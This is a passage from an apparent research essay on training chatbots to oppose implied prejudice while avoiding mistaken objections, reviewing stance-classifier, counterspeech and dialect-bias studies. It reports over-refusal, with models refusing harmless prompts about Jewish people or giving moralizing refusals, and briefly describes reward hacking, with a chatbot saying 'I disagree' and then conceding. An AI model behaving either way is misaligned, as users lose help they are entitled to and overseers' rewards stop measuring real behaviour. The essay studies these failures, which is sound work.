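Even a perfect classifier of a chatbot's replies would not change those replies. Aldayel and Alokaili write that a balanced share of implied data "minimizes false agreement with harmful perspectives", but a false positive in their experiment is a disagreeing reply that the classifier marked as agreeing. Reducing false positives therefore only makes the measurement more accurate. By contrast, the adapters that Sun and colleagues trained to make race more salient did change the model's own answers.

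Training a model to judge whether behavior follows a social rule may not teach it to follow the rule itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NormGym*, a simulated world in which a newcomer enters a community, such as a café, with an arbitrary, unstated rule and must infer it from what others do and from the public penalties for breaking it. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by reinforcement learning on different tasks, then tested it on rules left out of training. To succeed, the model had to finish its errand without breaking the rule.

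| Training task | Success on new rules |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Judge whether another's action breaks the rule | 0.0% |
| Choose an allowed action | 2.0% |
| Pick the rule from a list | 3.9% |
| Judge others and choose actions | 13.7% |

Learning to judge others' conduct did not improve the model's own unless it also practised acting. The percentages are consistent with a test of 51 episodes, three for each of 17 rules, which would make the best result only seven successes. The rules were also deliberately arbitrary, unlike a norm against prejudice, which appears many times in models' training text.

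GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% of episodes when it had to infer the rule and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. A developer can likewise tell a chatbot not to go along with prejudice, but the chatbot still has to recognize when a remark implies prejudice.

Few studies measure whether training changes a chatbot's stance toward prejudiced remarks, and Lin and Li described work on reducing implicit bias in language models as still limited.

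### Filtering the training data

One way to use a stance classifier is to remove conversations in which someone goes along with a hostile remark from a chatbot's training data. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) showed why removing offensive words is not enough. They labelled 2,000 Reddit threads, along with replies from DialoGPT and GPT-3, to create the ToxiChat dataset, which is easy to confuse with the later ToxicChat.

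People agreed with 42% of offensive comments and 13% of inoffensive ones. The researchers suggest that people who object to an offensive comment often don't reply, so the recorded replies are mostly sympathetic. DialoGPT's developers had removed Reddit threads with offensive phrases before training it. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's, but it was still almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

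Filtering by stance would address this more directly if the classifier were good enough, but the best one Baheti and colleagues trained had a macro F1 of only 0.53 across agreement, disagreement and neutrality. They also tried two ways of controlling a dialogue model's replies. With the better method, the model agreed with offensive comments 19% less often and produced 29% fewer offensive replies than without it.

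Even with a better classifier, a filter removes examples of agreement without adding examples of good objections, so the model may learn to change the subject.

### Rewarding the expected stance

Reinforcement learning can encourage objections as well as discourage agreement. A simple reward for a reply $y$ to a message $x$ would be

$$R(x,y) = h(x)\,[D(x,y) - A(x,y)] + (1 - h(x))\,Q(x,y),$$

where $h$ is the probability that the message implies a degrading claim, $D$ and $A$ are the probabilities that the reply disagrees or agrees with that claim, and $Q$ is the ordinary reward for a helpful answer. The first part matters most when the insult is clear, and the second when it is doubtful.

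Here are some invented values for replies to the remark about Chinese food and a virus.

| Reply | $D$ | $A$ | $Q$ | Reward if $h=0.6$ | Reward if $h=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fair point." | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.5 | −0.31 | −0.78 |
| Says that a virus has no nationality and asks what the user meant | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Accuses the user of racism | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

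The reward favours the reply that rejects the claim without accusing anyone when the meaning is uncertain, and the accusation when the insult is almost certain. A developer who thinks an accusation is rarely the best reply would have to give more weight to $Q$.

The current classifiers in *EMBRACE* could not supply $D$ and $A$. Their training data excluded neutral replies, about a fifth of the total, so they would have to label every evasive answer as agreement or disagreement. They also classify stance toward the user's message rather than toward the claim it implies. Even a better classifier could be exploited, because reinforcement learning tends to find replies that a reward scores too highly. For example, a chatbot might learn to open with "I disagree" and then concede all the user's points.

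Recent work supports parts of this approach. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) trained agents to play a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. Agents rewarded only for the task coordinated worse than agents also rewarded for being predictable, aligning their values with the other player's and recognising which player had the advantage. The designers could calculate those extra rewards from the game, but there is no equivalent way to calculate a reward for an insinuation.

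*SAVOIR* (2026) scores each utterance in a social interaction by its share of the credit for the outcome, then trains a reward model to predict that score from the context. This could help when a bland reply causes harm several turns later because it let an insult become part of the common ground. But *SAVOIR* rewards social skill, so a speaker may score well by agreeing.

*CLUE* (2026) trains models to interpret conversations, using examples that people have annotated for emotions, the purpose of each turn and norm violations. It uses reinforcement learning to reward social inferences supported by evidence. This could improve $h$, the estimate of whether a message implies an insult, but a model that detects an insult must still learn how to respond to it.

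### Writing the rule before the reply

*ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence about replies. It contains 58,137 conversations in which one speaker says something troubling and the other responds constructively. GPT-3 drafted the troubling remarks, partly to spare people from writing them. Crowd workers chose or wrote a rule of thumb for each situation, then wrote a reply based on it. The instructions encouraged the workers to ask questions before confronting the speaker, show empathy and suggest a better course.

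Some of the conversations began with posts from the *Social Bias Frames* data, which include a written statement of what each post implies. The researchers turned those statements into rules. For example, a post asking whether a man should be expected to cook and clean implies that women should do the housework, and the matching rule would be that it is wrong to think so. Such a rule specifies which claim the model should oppose, which the labels in *EMBRACE* do not.

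Kim and colleagues trained two versions of a dialogue model called Prost. One learned to write only the reply, and the other learned to write a rule before the reply. They tested both on offensive Reddit comments from ToxiChat, which were not in Prost's dialogue training data. They used an automatic classifier to label the stance of each reply.

| Model | Disagreed | Agreed | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
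| GPT-3 | 11.2% | 18.6% | 70.2% |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 90.0% |
| BlenderBot 2 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 95.3% |
| Prost, reply only | 14.8% | 7.3% | 77.9% |
| Prost, rule then reply | 38.7% | 4.6% | 56.7% |

Writing the rule first more than doubled the rate of disagreement. Instruct GPT-3 and BlenderBot 2, both upgrades of earlier models, rarely agreed with offensive comments, but they were neutral at least 90% of the time. A test that counted only agreement would therefore have ranked BlenderBot 2 above Prost.

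These figures depend on automatic stance labels, which were unreliable on this dataset when Baheti and colleagues tested them. The comments also included open insults, so the results don't show how Prost handles hints. A second classifier marked as offensive 19.3% of the replies with rules and 6.0% of those without. Some were probably false alarms, because a reply that objects to comparing gay people to animals has to mention the comparison.

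Rules can also guide a chatbot without retraining it. Kim and colleagues trained a separate model, Canary, to read a conversation, judge whether it needs caution and write a suitable rule. When they added Canary's rules to GPT-3's prompt, human judges preferred the resulting replies by a wide margin. Developers can update a separate model like this when norms change. But Canary's judgements matched the test labels only 77% of the time, and it sometimes flagged casual conversation as needing caution. Most of the workers who supplied the rules in its training data were white, liberal-leaning Americans.

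Later projects also train models to write objections. The training tasks in *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) include stating what an implicitly hateful comment means and sustaining a counter-argument through a whole dialogue. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) fine-tunes Llama 2 on 500 pairs of hateful remarks and replies and on 5,020 Reddit conversations in which someone intervened.

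A model trained only on such data can do well in training by opposing everyone, because the right response in every example is to oppose the speaker. Kim and colleagues warn of this danger, and they mixed in ordinary conversations. Besides conversations about neutral topics like the weather, the model needs harmless remarks that closely resemble insults, such as a complaint about the phrase "Chinese virus".

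### Learning norms from what people write and accept

A developer could try to learn rules from a community's behaviour instead of writing them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with text that people have written online. A language model turns each text into a question that the text answers, and the model being trained writes several answers to that question. A judge model scores these answers, using the original text as a reference. The best and worst answers form a preference pair.

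Direct preference optimization, a common alternative to reinforcement learning, can then train on the pairs without a separate reward model. For a question $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is now the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model.

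The method improved general helpfulness. On a test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, Mistral-7B won 35.9% of comparisons after this training and 26.6% after the same training on a standard set of prompts. Replacing the reference texts with random ones cut its win rate to 16.7%, so the content of the texts mattered. Accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test hardly changed.

Neither test shows how the model replies to implied prejudice. The word "implicit" in the paper's title refers to writers' apparent values, not to hints. If the original text is a sneer at immigrants, the judge may reward answers that resemble it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly address harmful content.

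In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) infer what a community accepts from the replies it has kept, upvoted or continued. They turn these replies into lists of numbers and assume that a new reply is more acceptable the closer it is to many accepted replies in similar conversations. On seven Reddit forums, this method picked the reply that users preferred in 57% to 72% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 65% to 80% for a model trained on preference labels. When the researchers trained a model on preference pairs chosen this way, judges preferred it to a model with ordinary fine-tuning in 54% to 58% of comparisons.

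Gerard and Volkova stress that acceptance is not endorsement, a distinction that matters for implied hostility. Baheti and colleagues found that people on Reddit agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with inoffensive ones. Accepted replies to a snide remark may therefore be mostly sympathetic to it, and a method that imitates them would teach the model to join in. The model would learn a descriptive norm, in the sense used earlier, when the task calls for an injunctive one.

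The same difficulty appears in a small experiment, *Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok et al., 2023), which had a GPT-4 assistant infer a group's norm from an economic game. In the game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The assistant learned to make the same offers as the group, and when 80% of the simulated players were selfish, about 80% of the runs produced a selfish assistant. A developer would not want a chatbot to copy a group's contempt for outsiders as faithfully.

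The norm also failed to transfer. An assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars became much more generous when the players divided grams of medicine. A chatbot that learned to object to insinuations about refugees might similarly miss one about disabled people, so tests should include insinuations about groups that the training left out.

Models also struggle to tell a norm from a habit. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer in a group of models that discussed exam questions. The group ignored anyone who broke a hidden rule, such as a requirement to include a certain symbol. It also had quirks that nobody enforced. Newcomers that followed the rule better tended to copy more of the quirks, even when the researchers penalised copying them. A chatbot trained on replies from campaigners could likewise pick up their slogans and indignation along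 with the norm.

### An experiment that would test the claim

To test the claim that training on implied opinions makes a chatbot less likely to go along with implied prejudice, researchers would need to train chatbots and examine what they write. They could train several copies of one model, each on the same number of examples.

| Training data | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | Baseline for the effect of extra training |
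| Open insults with good replies | Whether open examples are enough |
| Half open and half implied insults, with good replies | Whether implied examples add anything |
| The same mixture, with the implied claim written out before each reply | Whether stating the claim helps |

Every set except the first should include the same number of harmless lookalikes, with replies that don't object. In each set, half of the good replies should ask a question or calmly correct the claim, so the model doesn't learn that objecting means scolding.

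The test remarks should come from different sources than the training remarks and concern different groups. Researchers should pair each implied insult with a harmless remark that uses nearly the same words in another context. Before testing, annotators who have not seen any replies should write down what each remark implies, and the researchers should set aside remarks on which the annotators disagree. Other annotators, who don't know which model wrote each reply, should then mark whether it opposes, accepts or avoids the implied claim.

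If 60% of replies oppose the implied claim after training on open insults, testing each model on about 350 remarks would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. The researchers should also repeat the training with different random starting points, because Llama's scores in *EMBRACE* varied widely between splits.

The claim would hold if the model trained on the mixture objected to more implied insults than the model trained on open insults, without objecting more often to the harmless counterparts. If the two models did equally well, open examples would be enough, which Mistral's scores as a classifier weakly support. If the mixture led to more objections to both insults and their harmless counterparts, the model would have learned to be suspicious of certain topics rather than to understand what people imply.

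## Checking that enforcing norms does not silence the people it should include

A model that has learned to associate certain topics with hostility will burden some users more than others. A Black user might greet a friend with a reclaimed slur, an insult that members of the targeted group now also use in friendship or pride. A Chinese user might joke about a virus and their own family's cooking. A Catholic might say that marriage joins a man and a woman, and a conservative might ask why the government houses refugees before veterans. A chatbot that has learned to oppose implied hostility could object to all of these remarks.

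The two aims conflict here because a model can raise its norm alignment by opposing more remarks of every kind, including opinions it is supposed to represent.

### Why most objections could be mistaken

Suppose that 2% of 10,000 conversations contain implied hostility, and that a detector finds 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless conversations. A chatbot that objected whenever the detector flagged a conversation would make $0.9 \times 200 = 180$ correct objections and $0.05 \times 9{,}800 = 490$ mistaken ones, so 73% of its objections would be mistaken.

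If $h$ is the share of conversations that are hostile, $r$ the share of those that the detector finds and $f$ the false positive rate, the mistaken share is

$$\frac{f(1-h)}{f(1-h) + rh}.$$

Catching more of the hostile conversations would barely reduce the share of objections that are mistaken, which would still be 71% if the detector caught every one. Correct objections outnumber mistaken ones only if the false positive rate falls below about 1.8%. This problem is hard to see on a typical test set, which contains a much larger share of hostile conversations than ordinary use does. If half of the conversations were hostile, only 5% of the same detector's objections would be mistaken.

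Now suppose one group of users takes part in 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of the group's harmless conversations. Everything else stays the same.

| | Other users | Group with a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct objections | 162 | 18 |
| Mistaken objections | 441 | 98 |
| Share of objections that are mistaken | 73% | 84% |
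| Chance of at least one mistaken objection in 20 harmless conversations | 64% | 88% |

The overall false positive rate would be 5.5%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would hardly notice the problem. The last row assumes that errors are random, but if the detector reacts to a dialect, it will flag the same people repeatedly.

### Human replies contain the same error

Copying human replies would not avoid the problem. In the data that Aldayel and Alokaili collected, people opposed neutral messages more often than chatbots did, and expert counter-speakers did so most often. *EMBRACE* permits only agreement or neutrality toward such messages, so the experts broke the norm they seemed to follow when replying to toxic ones. The difference between people and chatbots was far larger than chance would explain (chi-square 272.66, $p<0.001$), but that statistic does not measure how often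 either group objected.

The researchers suggest that experts may have grown used to expecting the worst and fighting back. Another explanation is that the experts were answering fictional haters, so even "We don't need to make everything about race" came from a character they knew had a hostile purpose. A chatbot trained on that sentence and its reply, without the character's history, would learn to oppose the sentence no matter who wrote it.

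### Dialect and the people who label it

Research on older toxicity detectors shows how such errors can fall on one group. Perspective, a Jigsaw tool that scores how toxic a text seems, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. Speakers of African American English use the first sentence without hostility.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two large collections of labelled tweets. The first classifier called 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second called 26.0% of non-abusive tweets in African American English abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. Among tweets that annotators had marked as toxic or spam, the classifiers more often mislabelled those in white-aligned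 English as harmless.

The first classifier's overall accuracy hid its bias, because it was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Annotators had labeled about 77% of all tweets in that collection "offensive", and a higher share of those in African American English, so overusing the label lowered the classifier's accuracy only slightly. The 46.3% figure may even be too low, because it counts only tweets that annotators had judged inoffensive, and they may themselves have misread the dialect.

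To test that possibility, Sap and colleagues had new annotators judge 1,351 tweets. When the researchers told annotators about a tweet's dialect, the average rating of how likely African American English tweets were to offend someone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some annotators may have lowered their ratings to avoid looking prejudiced, but the result shows that information about the speaker changes the label.

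Annotators' own attitudes also affect their ratings, though less for dialect than for prejudice. In the first study in *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people rated 15 posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and posts in African American English as slightly more racist (0.09). Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect. Replacing white annotators with Black ones therefore might not fix dialect errors, but choosing annotators with different beliefs could greatly change which prejudiced remarks a model learns to detect.

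Later systems still make dialect errors. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used toxicity model gave African American English toxicity scores that were, on average, 1.8 times as high as those for standard English. The reward models used in post-training also tend to favour standard English. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found them 4% less accurate on African American text. A developer who rewards a model for upholding a norm may therefore also reward it for avoiding a dialect.

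### Reclaimed words and refusals of harmless requests

Platforms are now replacing Perspective with language models that read a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether such systems can recognise reclaimed slurs. They gave four general-purpose models and four moderation systems 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had labelled the posts as reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement with the community's majority label, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was lowest for the n-word. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that, after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

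One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as a harmful request. Its developers had built it to screen requests to chatbots, not ordinary posts. But it also flagged nearly all the derogatory posts, which suggests that it reacted to the word regardless of how the writer used it.

The labels limit how well any system could do. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected them for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* from 21 community members, whose agreement was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06 for the n-word and at most 0.21 for the other two slurs. With so few annotators per post and so little agreement, one person could often reverse the majority. The annotators also assumed that the writer belonged to the group, which a system cannot learn from the text alone. The low kappas therefore partly reflect real ambiguity, though that does not justify flagging everything.

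The systems in that audit are old, and all of them classify text. Chatbots can also silence people by refusing to answer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused a prompt that expressed pride in being Jewish on the ground that a reply might seem discriminatory. Many of the mistaken refusals also involved prompts about political disagreement or persuasion, such as a request for help with a website about free speech.

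Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it complied with harmful ones (−0.03). On one benchmark, Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%. At least on these tests, a developer can prevent harmful answers without accepting many mistaken refusals.

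Al Hasan and Biswas grouped prompts by the people they mention, who may not be the people who wrote them. Jewish users probably mention being Jewish more often than others do, but the study did not measure error rates by writer. Errors can also affect people whom the text does not mention. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which a toxicity scorer rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

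The labels give reason to worry that a model would wrongly object to what conservatives say, but they don't measure how often it would. The anti-Black posts in *Annotators with Attitudes* included "Where is white history month?", and conservative annotators rated such posts as less racist than liberals did (a correlation of −0.44). Some widely used datasets were labeled by annotators recruited for their liberal views. A model trained on those labels would object to remarks that many conservatives consider ordinary. Whether each objection is a mistake depends on the norm. An objection to the history-month question would be debatable under a rule against treating a group as less than human, but not under a rule against anything racially resentful. Religious statements raise the same problem, since a believer may describe a doctrine about marriage without expressing contempt for anyone.

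### When nobody objects

A defender of strict norms can reply that leaving a prejudiced remark unanswered also excludes people. Those the remark targets may stop taking part, and nobody would record the loss of their opinions as a moderation error.

The evidence for this reply is indirect. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Black participants rated anti-Black posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 and 3.59 out of 5). Baheti and colleagues suggest that objectors on Reddit often stay silent, which is also consistent with the reply. Neither study tracked whether people left. A direct test would compare how many members of the targeted groups kept posting in similar forums with and without objections to prejudice.

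The reply is strongest for forums and group chats, where the targets of a remark may be reading. They are usually absent from a private conversation with a chatbot, so they cannot be driven out if the chatbot fails to object. A mistaken objection, however, can drive out the user. Failing to object could still do harm by strengthening the user's prejudice, which other people may encounter later.

At the base rate in the first example, the detector leads to 2.7 mistaken objections for each correct one. The chatbot would therefore do better to stay silent unless a correct objection does at least 2.7 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. For the group with the 10% error rate, the ratio is 5.4. A developer therefore has good reason to set a higher threshold for objecting in private conversations than in a shared forum.

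### Deciding whose labels count

Developers can make a detector less one-sided by keeping the labels on which annotators disagree. If two of five annotators label a remark an insult, a classifier can learn "40%" instead of "harmless", and the chatbot can treat the remark as possibly insulting. Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey such methods in *Beyond Consensus* and note that most fairness evaluations in this field describe differences without setting a standard for fairness.

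These methods tend to predict dissenters' views least accurately. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) used 15 algorithms to predict individual annotators' ratings in 46 English datasets. Prediction error was larger for annotators who disagreed with others more often. Each standard deviation of disagreement added 0.025 to the normalised squared error, or about 250 to the squared error on a scale with a range of 100. The number of ratings an annotator had supplied made no significant difference, so collecting more labels from dissenters may not solve the problem. However, the study was correlational, and some apparent dissenters may have been careless.

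Jury learning makes the choice of annotators explicit. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a system to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. A developer decides how many jury seats go to each kind of person. The system repeatedly draws annotators to fill those seats, predicts their votes and combines the results.

Suppose that 30% of one group and 80% of another would call a remark hostile. On a jury of 12 with six seats for each group, an average of 55% of members would call it hostile. With nine seats for the first group and three for the second, the figure falls to 42.5%, and a majority rule would usually give the opposite verdict.

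When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, their choices changed 14% of the system's classifications. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset would have supplied by default. The system also predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better. Someone still has to choose the jury, and its votes are only predictions. Lowmanstone and colleagues did not test jury learning, but if their result holds for it, its predictions would be least accurate for the dissenters a developer might most want to include. Filling seats by race would also do little to reduce dialect errors if Black and white annotators judge dialect alike. The disagreement over reclaimed slurs shows that one or two seats cannot represent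 a community. To reduce dialect errors, I would give priority to people who know the dialect, whatever their race.

### Asking first, and disagreeing without refusing

A chatbot can reduce mistaken objections by asking what the user meant. Users and mental health professionals in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) wanted chatbots to ask clarifying questions before refusing. Developers would probably have to train chatbots to do this, since *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. That study concerned ambiguity in general, and asking politely about an insinuation may be harder.

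In the base-rate example, suppose the chatbot asks a question in all 670 conversations that the detector flags. If 90% of the harmless speakers clear up the misunderstanding and 30% of the hostile ones convince the chatbot that they meant no harm, the chatbot makes 49 mistaken objections and 126 correct ones. The share of objections that are mistaken falls from 73% to 28%. But 490 people who meant no harm still have to explain themselves, and speakers of a misunderstood dialect would have to do so more often than others. The question should also have a plausible innocent purpose. "Do you mean the name of the virus or where it came from?" is easier to answer than "What are you implying?"

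A mistake also does more harm if the chatbot refuses to answer than if it rejects an implied claim and still answers the question. For example, it can say that Chinese people are not to blame for a virus and then set out the evidence on travel bans.

Current models tend to combine refusal with disapproval. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, 200 harmful requests. The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of refusals and cited their own rules in only 6%. The OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. Moral disapproval may suit a request for help with violence, but if models refuse harmless requests in the same way, a misunderstood user gets a reprimand instead of an answer. Li and colleagues did not measure how users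 react to these refusals.

A chatbot can object to a user's language and then help with the request, but this approach has limits. The chatbot may still need to refuse a request for a racist joke. And a user who greets a friend with a reclaimed word gets an unwanted lecture even if the chatbot helps afterward.

### A check before and after training

To find out whether norm training silences anyone, a developer needs to measure both the opinions a model expresses and how it responds to users. Representativeness, or how closely a model's unprompted answers match a group's, measures only the opinions. A model could match Black Americans' survey answers perfectly and still object to the way some of them write.

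1. Before norm training, measure representativeness for each group, on contested topics such as immigration and on unrelated ones.
2. Collect harmless messages for each group of speakers, including matched messages in different dialects, reclaimed words, and religious and political opinions from several sides. Have members of the group and people outside it confirm that the messages are harmless.
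3. Add implied insults in the same dialects and from the same political sides, to measure how many the model misses.
4. Record whether each reply answers, asks a question, disagrees or refuses.
5. Repeat every measurement after norm training, and on a copy of the model that received the same amount of training on ordinary conversations. The copy shows which changes any further training would have caused.

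For a group $g$, the extra rise in mistaken objections is

$$(f_g^{\text{after}} - f_g^{\text{before}}) - (f_{\text{others}}^{\text{after}} - f_{\text{others}}^{\text{before}}).$$

If the false positive rate rises from 3% to 10% for the group and from 2% to 4% for everyone else, the group's rate rises by 5 percentage points more. The test sets need about 435 harmless messages from each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%.

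Published studies have run parts of this check. Santurkar and colleagues compared base and post-trained models group by group, but the post-training used general human feedback rather than norm training. Kim and colleagues trained models to object to prejudice and measured how often they did, but didn't compare errors across groups of speakers. Aldayel and Alokaili compared a classifier's errors on implied and open opinions, not across groups of speakers. Chance and Chang measured how definitions in a prompt changed errors on three communities' words, without retraining the models or surveying their opinions. None of these studies measured both representativeness and error rates by group before and after norm training, so we can't tell from them whether a model that became better at opposing prejudice also represented some group less well or made more errors on its speech.
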